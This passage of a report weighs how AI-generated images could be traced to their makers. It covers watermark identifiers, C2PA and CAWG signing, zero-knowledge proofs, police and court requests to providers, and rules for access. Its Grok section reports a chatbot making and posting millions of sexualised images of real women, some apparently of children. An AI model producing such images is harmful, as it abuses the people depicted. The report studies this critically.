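| Random identifier | Provider, while the log lasts | Provider, while the log lasts | Whatever is still in the log | Yes, for one image, one user or everyone | 128 bits; one lookup to trace |
| Keyed hash | Provider, while it has the key | Provider, while it has the key | All images made with the keys still in existence | Yes, month by month | 128 bits; about a second to search a month |
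| Encrypted number | Holder of the key | Key holder with the customer list | All images made with that key | Only by destroying the key or the customer's entry | 128 bits; one decryption |
| Split key | Any three key holders | Three key holders with the customer list | Nothing, unless it reaches three holders | As above, but enough holders must destroy their shares | 320 bits; three partial decryptions |
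| Group signature | Opening authority | Opening authority with the register | All signed images, if it reaches the opening key | Only by destroying the opening key or the user's entry | About 2,700 bits; milliseconds |
| Anonymous credential | Nobody | Nobody | No names, though a thief with the issuer's key can create false credentials | There is no link to delete | About 2,400 bits; milliseconds |

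Deleting a customer's entry from the provider's list removes the name, but anyone with the decryption key can still link that customer's images to each other. If the provider erases account 4471, for example, a key holder can still tell that the flood picture and the caricature both came from that account.

The random identifier is probably the best choice for most image generators. It is the simplest design, fits in a watermark, and protects users better as the log expires. The split key is better where tracing must remain possible for years and nobody trusts a single company with that power.

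### When the signature itself identifies someone

A file's signature can reveal who made the file, even if it contains no user identifier. Every C2PA manifest comes with an X.509 certificate for the key that signed it. Christian Paquin explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that anyone can link two files signed with the same certificate, even if the certificate contains no name. The organisation that issued the certificate can also recognise it wherever it appears.

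This does little harm when a provider signs for all its users. Millions of people's pictures carry OpenAI's certificate, which shows only that OpenAI's service made them. The risk arises when a user's own device signs the pictures. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, an issuer can give a certificate to one instance of a product, such as the copy of an app on one phone. If that copy signed every picture with the same certificate, the certificate would link the pictures just as a hashed user identifier does.

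C2PA's implementation guidance includes little about this. Its advice on privacy in signing is one sentence recommending that companies consider industry best practices.

NorthSec (2026), a security conference where Paquin spoke in May, describes Paquin as a member of Microsoft Research's cryptography team. Paquin compares four ways to protect signers:

- **A self-signed certificate.** Users create their own certificates and reuse them. This suits an artist who wants a recognisable pseudonym, but all the artist's files remain linkable.
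- **A new certificate for each file.** Strangers can't link the files, but the issuer can still recognise every certificate.
- **BBS signatures.** Neither strangers nor the issuer can link the files. C2PA would have to change its standard to allow them.
- **A zero-knowledge proof about an ordinary certificate.** The user signs normally, then replaces the certificate with a proof that a trusted issuer's valid certificate signed the file. Again, neither strangers nor the issuer can link the files.

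The last two would suit one of Paquin's examples, a photographer who documents human rights abuses for a news agency. The agency wants to confirm that a member of its network took the pictures, but doesn't want to be able to work out which one, in case a government forces it to name the photographer.

In an earlier draft, *C2PA Signer Privacy*, Paquin thought that single-use certificates would be hard to deploy because they complicate key management. Google has since deployed them on Pixel 10 phones, where each key and certificate signs only one image, as Lynch and Hanna (2025) describe in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*. The phone proves to Google's certificate issuer that the device and app are genuine, and it doesn't need a user account to do so.

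Google says that nobody, including Google, can use the credentials to link a person's pictures. The design prevents outsiders from doing this because no two images share a key. Google's servers, however, receive the certificate requests and could record the network addresses they come from, so the claim depends partly on Google choosing not to. Lynch and Hanna say that a strict no-logging policy forbids such recording.

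### Attaching a name on purpose

Some people want credit for their pictures. C2PA's own signature can't provide it, because since version 2.0 it has represented the software, service or device that made the file. For identifying people and organisations, C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* refers readers to the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), a separate standards group.

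The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) draft specification *Identity Assertion* (2024) defines an optional part of the manifest, the identity assertion, which has its own signature. This signature covers the statements that the named person wants to endorse. It also covers the hard binding, so a forger can't move the assertion to another picture. The provider's signature then covers the whole manifest, including the identity assertion.

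In slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025), the software attests to the edits and the use of AI, while the named person or organisation attests to who made the content and who appears in it.

A news organisation can sign an identity assertion with its own certificate. Individuals can use an aggregator, a company that checks their other identities and signs on their behalf. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions* lists what an aggregator can check: identity documents, websites, memberships, social media accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. In its example, from an Adobe service, one assertion lists accounts on Instagram, Behance, LinkedIn and Twitter.

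In that example, three of the accounts use the name "xyz", but the LinkedIn account uses "J Smith". An artist who wanted credit only as "xyz" would also have published a real name, so the software should let users choose which accounts to include in each picture.

A valid signature doesn't make the name reliable. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that anyone can create an issuer and assert any identity, so the Initiative's software trusts only the aggregators on an approved list. The specification's 2024 draft also describes an attacker who puts a genuine identity assertion into a new manifest with misleading statements around it. The draft offered optional fields to limit this, including "expected_countersigners". Version 1.3, which CAWG approved in August 2026, removed that field and similar ones. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF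 Newsletter #64* (2026) says nobody was known to have implemented them.

People can also remove the assertion later. In one of CAWG's examples, a human rights group receives footage of violence at a protest and redacts the name of the person who filmed it before publishing. This hides the name from the public, but not from anyone who has the earlier file.

An identity assertion could instead contain an anonymous credential. In an earlier draft, Paquin objects that C2PA's ordinary signature would still make the files linkable. This objection is strong for a camera with its own certificate, but much weaker for an AI service that signs everyone's images with the same one.

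### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

The best recent measurements for image provenance concern hiding individual fields. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) describes a way to replace a private field with a proof about it. For example, a photographer could delete the exact coordinates from a manifest and prove that the picture was taken within a certain distance of a city.

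On a MacBook with an M3 Max processor, a location proof took 0.64 seconds to make and 0.22 seconds to check, and it added 768 bytes to the file. A proof comparing face descriptions of 512 numbers took about 6.7 seconds to make and a third of a second to check.

The same method can hide the fingerprint that protects users from copied watermarks. Awan and Collomosse simulated 2,000 attacks that copied one picture's watermark onto another. A fingerprint designed to detect copies rejected all of them, while features from a general image classifier rejected only 418. The proofs took about six seconds each.

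These times probably understate how long a complete proof would take. Awan and Collomosse account for every step of the face calculation, and all the steps concern the distance between two descriptions, so none checks that the hidden description is the one in the signed record. Without that check, someone could cheat by using the public description as the hidden one, which would make the distance zero. C2PA uses SHA-256, and checking a single SHA-256 hash normally takes tens of thousands of steps in this kind of proof. The largest calculation they timed had about 4,100 steps and took 87 seconds.

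Awan and Collomosse also warn that if a service will prove whether a picture came from within any chosen distance of any chosen point, someone can keep asking until they have narrowed down the location. Redaction can also leak information, because the removed field's hash stays in the signed manifest. If the field contained little more than an email address, a stranger could recover it by hashing guesses, unless the software had added a secret random salt.

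None of these proofs hides the signer. The closest figures for one that does come from *zk-X509* (2026), which describes a blockchain identity system for proving that someone holds a valid X.509 certificate without revealing which one. Checking a certificate signature inside the proof system takes about 11.8 million computing cycles for ECDSA and 17.4 million for RSA, two common signature types. Cycles don't convert directly into seconds, so these figures can't be compared with the MacBook times.

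*Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) considers anonymous credentials based on ordinary signatures practical, and cites recent work by Google and Microsoft. Proofs about edits to whole images are harder. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes VerITAS, which can prove that someone only cropped or resized a C2PA-signed picture. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) says that VerITAS needs a lot of computing power and bandwidth, and proposes a simpler signature that survives cropping.

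### Which designs are in use

Paint and Photos use fresh identifiers, and Pixel 10 phones use single-use certificates. Neither fully matches the design with an expiring log, since Microsoft hasn't published a retention period for Paint's identifiers and Google says it keeps no log that could tie a certificate to a user. CAWG identity assertions are also in use for people who choose to be named.

No provider of a major image generator has publicly said that it protects user identifiers in its images with rotating keyed hashes, encrypted account numbers, split keys, group signatures or anonymous credentials. Keyed hashes and AES encryption are standard tools, and a provider could add either to an existing watermark, so the obstacle isn't always technical. Google DeepMind's *SynthID-Image* (2025) says that the message in its watermark can be adapted to different models, users and deployments,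 though this doesn't show that Google embeds anything about individual users.

The stronger protections for signers exist as prototypes. Paquin has published working code for BBS signatures and for zero-knowledge proofs about ordinary certificates. The BBS version uses a toy credential. The certificate version makes an anonymous copy of a normal C2PA file, but the copy uses a non-standard signature algorithm, so current C2PA checkers can't read it.

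## Who should be able to identify the maker of an image

A split key can stop a company from naming the designer unless three other organisations agree, but someone still has to decide when they should. A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake has a strong claim to know who made it. The mayor in the caricature may feel just as wronged, and any system that can identify who made the deepfake can also identify who made the caricature.

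### What victims need a name for

Deleting a fake image doesn't stop the person who made it from making another. The victim needs that person's name to sue them or get a court order against them. Fraud victims also need the maker's name, since deleting a fake video doesn't return their money. A log of AI-related incidents from Northern Ireland's police service (PSNI, 2026) includes sexual deepfakes, threats made with an AI voice and a scam that used an AI-generated video.

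The best evidence that user data helps police concerns child sexual abuse material. US law requires online services to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), whose CyberTipline passes reports to police. According to The Washington Times (2026), eight companies sent 17 million reports in 2025, or 81% of the total, but the law doesn't specify what a report should contain. In The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into 8 tech giants*, NCMEC accuses the companies of leaving out location data and other information about users. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) quotes NCMEC as saying that millions of reports lack basic information, which allows "sexual offenders to remain freely online".

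Senator Chuck Grassley, who opened an inquiry into the eight companies in April 2026, said Amazon had deliberately designed its systems not to collect information about users. That design left investigators with little information to work with, though privacy advocates would normally praise it. The companies have since improved their reports, and NCMEC says police can now investigate offenders more effectively, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

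### The Grok images

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added a feature to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. According to *Class Action Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against xAI, a user could tag Grok in a post and ask it to alter someone else's picture, and Grok would publish the result. Many users asked it to undress women. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok made and posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) says that xAI restricted the feature on 8 January.

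The requests for these pictures were public posts, so anyone could find the account that requested a picture without needing a watermark. But if the account used a nickname, only X's or xAI's records could show who owned it.

xAI's records contained a good deal. Fernández (2026), an xAI executive, told Grassley in a letter that the company's reports to NCMEC include names, email addresses and phone numbers where available, along with IP addresses and session data that help locate the user. xAI keeps this data for 12 months. After NCMEC complained in late 2025 that the reports lacked detail, xAI resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by 10 January, so it must already have held much of the missing information.

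### Whom the records identified

xAI says its reports have led to arrests. Brittain (2026), in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, quotes the company's figures for 2026 from a lawsuit it filed in July: 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to NCMEC and at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. The share of reported users whom police arrest could be higher, since one user may be the subject of several reports and investigations take time. The figures are also doubtful, because Fernández had put the year's reports at more than 127,000 in April.

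xAI's lawsuit accuses a South Carolina man of using Grok to make sexual images of adults and children. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reports that he uploaded photographs to two accounts between 8 December and 18 February. In its complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026), xAI says he opened accounts "using false identities". Police arrested him on 26 February.

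The South Carolina Attorney General's *Four Upstate men arrested on Child Sexual Abuse Material charges* (2026) says that a CyberTipline report led investigators to him, but does not name the company that sent it. xAI's records may therefore have identified him despite the false names. He faces charges of possessing and distributing abuse material and has not been convicted. A CyberTipline report also led to a separate arrest in the state in June, over material that allegedly included AI-generated images, according to WRHI's *York Man Arrested on Multiple Child Sexual Exploitation Charges* (2026).

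In January the FBI got a warrant for another man's conversations with Grok in a stalking case. It received the prompts for about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the victim's wife, according to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*. The records helped show what the suspect had done, but the FBI already knew who he was, as the Stanford legal scholar Pfefferkorn (2026) points out in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*.

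None of these cases shows that a victim of the public posts on X learned who had requested an image. British police had recorded almost no such cases by mid-January 2026. Avon and Somerset Police's *Offences mentioning GROK august 2025- 13 January 2026* (2026) reports one crime record containing the word "grok", which was a typing error for "from". North Yorkshire Police and Greater Manchester Police (2026) found no relevant records either, and Cleveland Police held no information. Keyword searches miss cases that officers described in other words, and the UK's new offence of creating such images had not yet taken effect.

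Failures to identify an image's maker may have more to do with policing than with records. *Grok, Nudification and Addressing Online Harms to Women and Girls* (Herdale, 2026) cites a review that found every British police force can carry out digital investigations, but forces don't do so routinely for violence against women and are missing chances to identify perpetrators.

### Blaming the user or the company

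Many of the people and groups acting for victims have taken action against xAI, the company that makes Grok. The British MP Jess Asato is asking a court to bar Grok from making sexualised images of her, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). In the Netherlands, Offlimits (2026), which campaigns against online abuse, served a writ on xAI and X. The Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) calls for enforcement against xAI. Regulators have also acted against the companies. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) demands that xAI stop creating and distributing such images.

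Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) describes a statement in which X warned users of suspensions and legal consequences but did not apologize for how Grok worked. In the South Carolina case, xAI wants the defendant to pay its costs if his alleged victims sue the company.

Good user records can therefore help a company shift the blame to its users. With at least 1.8 million images, no court could deal with the requests one at a time, and Grok would have prevented the harm by refusing to make the images. Tracing is a poor substitute for a working safeguard, though it is a reasonable way to pursue people who get around one.

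Victims may need anonymity too. Four people are suing xAI under pseudonyms over Grok images, and KQED reports that the judge rejected xAI's attempt to overturn the order that allows this. If they had to sue under their real names, anyone who looked up the case could connect them with the images.

### The case for leaving makers anonymous

The person who drew the mayor has committed no crime, but may lose a job or a council contract if the mayor's office learns who they are. Others could lose more, such as a refugee who uses an image generator to show what a secret prison looked like, or an employee who illustrates a safety failure for a journalist. Some of these people would not make the picture if they thought a government could trace it. This self-censorship is hard to measure because nobody can count the pictures that people decided not to make.

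According to World Privacy Forum, C2PA acknowledges in its documentation that malicious actors, potentially including states, could misuse the system. C2PA tells developers to let creators choose what to include, but companies that build products with C2PA could ignore that guidance. World Privacy Forum also notes that missing metadata can make viewers trust a file less. If so, creators could feel pressure to identify themselves even where the law doesn't require it.

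WITNESS wants the public to have more information about the tools used to make an image and less about the people who used them. It objected that the EU's second draft code made the whole provenance chain optional, which gave up transparency about AI systems to address a privacy risk that only part of the data creates.

Investigators also tend to find new uses for data that a company already holds. Google stored phone users' locations for its map service, and police then asked it to identify everyone who had been near a crime scene. Pfefferkorn says these requests, known as geofence warrants, grew to more than a quarter of the US warrants Google received. Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply.

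A copyright dispute affected OpenAI's users in a similar way. OpenAI says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that a court order in the newspaper's lawsuit required it to keep consumer ChatGPT and API content indefinitely, an obligation that ended on 26 September 2025. *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes a later demand for 20 million private conversations. Most of the people who wrote them probably had nothing to do with the dispute. A court can therefore make a provider keep logs it promised to delete after 30 days, for reasons its users could not have foreseen.

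### The ChatGPT warrant

*DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data* (Brewster, 2025) revealed the first known US federal warrant for OpenAI user data. Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child abuse material. The administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some of the prompts and responses.

The investigators then asked OpenAI for information about whoever had entered those prompts. They requested the person's other conversations, the names and addresses on the relevant accounts, and payment data (Pfefferkorn, 2025, *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*). OpenAI sent a spreadsheet, whose contents aren't public. Police have arrested a suspect, and according to the headline of heise online's *Precedent*, the ChatGPT data identified the administrator. That may overstate the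 data's role, because the undercover conversations could have given investigators other clues.

Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited because the prompt and the long responses were specific enough to match a single account. She is more worried about broader requests. If OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably list every account that entered a given prompt, and investigators could ask for that list without suspecting anyone on it. She asks whether OpenAI would resist if the prompts concerned a protest, an abortion or someone's immigration status. The agency that sought the warrant has used WhatsApp data in an immigration-related investigation.

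A generation identifier in the image would make such broad searches less necessary. If the mayor's office persuaded police to investigate the caricature, the police might ask a provider for everyone who had requested a cartoon of the mayor that month. With the identifier, they could ask only about the request that produced the image and leave the other users alone. This is a good privacy argument for the identifier, but only if the provider refuses the broader search.

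US law probably protects the designer's prompt better than the designer's name. Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and the resulting images count as the contents of communications, for which the government needs a warrant. OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests also requires a warrant for content, but only a subpoena for other user information, and a subpoena often doesn't need a judge's approval. SpaceXSI, as xAI now calls itself, says it requires "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", but doesn't specify that content requires a warrant. Someone who wants to know who made a picture already has the picture, and may need only the name.

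### How many requests, and how long the data lasts

Government requests to OpenAI have grown more than elevenfold in 18 months. The table combines figures from OpenAI's reports for the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025 with the latest numbers in its *Trust & transparency*.

| Period | Requests without content | Requests for content | Emergency requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
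| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 non-content requests and 62 of 75 content requests. Anthropic received 22 requests in the same period, not counting requests to preserve data, and provided data for nine. The totals don't separate images from text, so they don't show how often anyone tried to trace an image.

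Government requests are far fewer than the reports that companies must make. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 159 for every government request. A court-order requirement would therefore cover only a small part of the information that leaves the company, unless it also applied to these reports.

The reports also don't depend on provenance data in the file. A provider that detects abuse material when a user uploads or generates it already knows the account. In the South Carolina stalking and dark-web investigations, police started from a suspect, a report or a prompt, and nobody is known to have decoded a watermark. The arrests are good evidence for keeping some account records, but little evidence for or against embedding an identifier in every image. An identifier would be more useful when a victim finds a picture on a forum and doesn't know which account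 made it.

Retention periods for prompts and images are mostly short. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes xAI's rule for content that users ask the company to delete and, on another page, xAI's terms for businesses. The figure for Anthropic's models comes from Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026).

| Data | How long the company keeps it |
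|---|---|
| OpenAI's API abuse logs | Up to 30 days by default |
| Data that US authorities ask OpenAI to preserve | Up to 90 days, with a 90-day extension |
| xAI content that a user asks to delete | Up to 30 more days |
| xAI content from business customers | Up to 30 days after the session, with exceptions |
| xAI data about users it reports to NCMEC | 12 months |
| User data from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 30 days, for safety work |
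| Microsoft's log of Paint identifiers, if it has one | Not published |

Axios also reports that in July 2026, after the company's coding tool had uploaded far more of customers' files than it needed, Musk promised to delete all user data uploaded until then. He was presumably talking about the coding tool's uploads, but taken literally, the promise would also have covered evidence about Grok images that xAI had told Grassley it would keep for a year.

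### Whether tracing reaches offenders

A careful offender can avoid all of this by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a home computer. That leaves no account or server log, and often no watermark. WITNESS warned the drafters of the EU code that individuals who use such models informally have no marking obligations at any stage, and that these individuals include people who deliberately spread disinformation. It wants developers to build marking into the models during training, and hosting sites to preserve it. Such a mark could help show that AI made an image, but when thousands of people download the same model, the mark can't identify which of them made the image.

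Offenders who use a commercial service can sign up with a throwaway email address and hide their network address. They can also strip the metadata, which platforms often remove anyway.

Many offenders take little care to hide their identity. The users who tagged Grok in January made their requests in public. The man in the stalking case allegedly typed his prompts into an account that the FBI could obtain by warrant. The dark-web administrator, who had good reason to be careful, described private ChatGPT conversations to a stranger. If xAI's account of the South Carolina case is right, the defendant used false names but kept returning to the same two accounts for ten weeks. Even people who run models at home can be careless. About 5% of the ComfyUI images in Marshall's study contained the path to a home folder, which normally includes a login name.

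These examples come from people who were caught or who shared files openly, so they can't show how many offenders take precautions. xAI's 244 arrests suggest that tracing identifies some offenders, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many others use local models. Stricter tracing might push more offenders to local models, leaving mostly careless offenders and ordinary customers, including the designer, on commercial services.

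Tracing is probably worthwhile against impulsive abuse by people who know the victim, but much less so against organised disinformation. A law meant to make every AI image traceable would burden everyone who uses commercial services without reaching the people best able to avoid being traced.

### India's plan to trace messages

India's 2021 rules apply a similar idea to private messages. They require large messaging services to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message in India when a court or an authorised government official orders it. WhatsApp, which encrypts messages so that it can't read them, challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court. Indian officials suggested the service could attach a hash to every message and use it to find the first sender.

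V. Kamakoti, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, had earlier proposed attaching the originator's details to each message, either openly or encrypted so that only WhatsApp could read them. Manoj Prabhakaran, a cryptographer at IIT Bombay, objected that offenders could use a modified app to falsify those details and frame someone else.

Hashing creates further problems. The phone number behind a hash is easy to guess. If the service hashes the text instead, anyone who changes one letter looks like a new originator. So does anyone who copies a rumour from a website and is the first to send it on WhatsApp. A database of text hashes would also let officials look up everyone who had sent a particular slogan. The service would have to record every message, because nobody can know in advance which one will matter.

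Image generators avoid some of these problems. The provider receives the prompt and makes the picture on its own server, so it has no encryption to break and can write the identifier itself. A generation record also identifies the account that made the image, which is better evidence than a record of who first shared it. But the provider would still have to keep records about millions of innocent people to find a few offenders, and a forged watermark could lead to the wrong account.

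### Rules for access

The obvious compromise is to let providers trace images but require a court order before they name anyone. A judge can check whether the image is unlawful and whether the request covers more people than necessary. Under the Indian rule, an official's order is enough, so a government that wants to identify a critic can approve its own request. US subpoenas have a similar weakness, which requiring a warrant for names as well as content would fix.

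A serious-crime threshold would prevent a mayor from identifying the maker of an image that merely offended them, but only if the list of crimes is precise. India's rule covers child sexual abuse material, but also "public order", which an official could stretch to include a caricature. A threshold based on sentence length could also exclude many deepfake victims. It would be better to name the offences, including sexual deepfakes of adults, and to let victims bring a civil claim.

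Some companies, including OpenAI (2026), already accept valid civil requests for user data. OpenAI says it will notify users before disclosing anything, where this is legal and appropriate. Notice would give the designer a chance to tell a court that the caricature is satire. OpenAI and Anthropic also promise to notify users of government requests, except in emergencies or where notice is legally prohibited. But notice can lead a stalker to destroy evidence, so a court should be able to delay it, preferably for a fixed period.

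An independent key holder could stop a provider from tracing images out of curiosity or under private pressure. OpenAI's 794 government requests average between four and five a day, which a few organisations could review carefully. They couldn't review its 700 daily reports to NCMEC, but those don't require anyone to decrypt an identifier. The key holders would need to be independent of the government as well as the company. Otherwise, a split key would offer little protection in the countries where dissidents need it most.

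Deleting log entries quickly limits the damage when the other rules fail, but a victim may not find an image until its entry has been deleted. Preservation requests can help. OpenAI's policy lets US authorities ask the company to save a user's data while they seek a warrant. Providers could let a victim's lawyer make a similar request by citing the image's generation identifier, and the provider would save that one log entry without revealing whose it is. A court would then have a few months to decide whether to release the name, and everyone else's entries would still expire on time.
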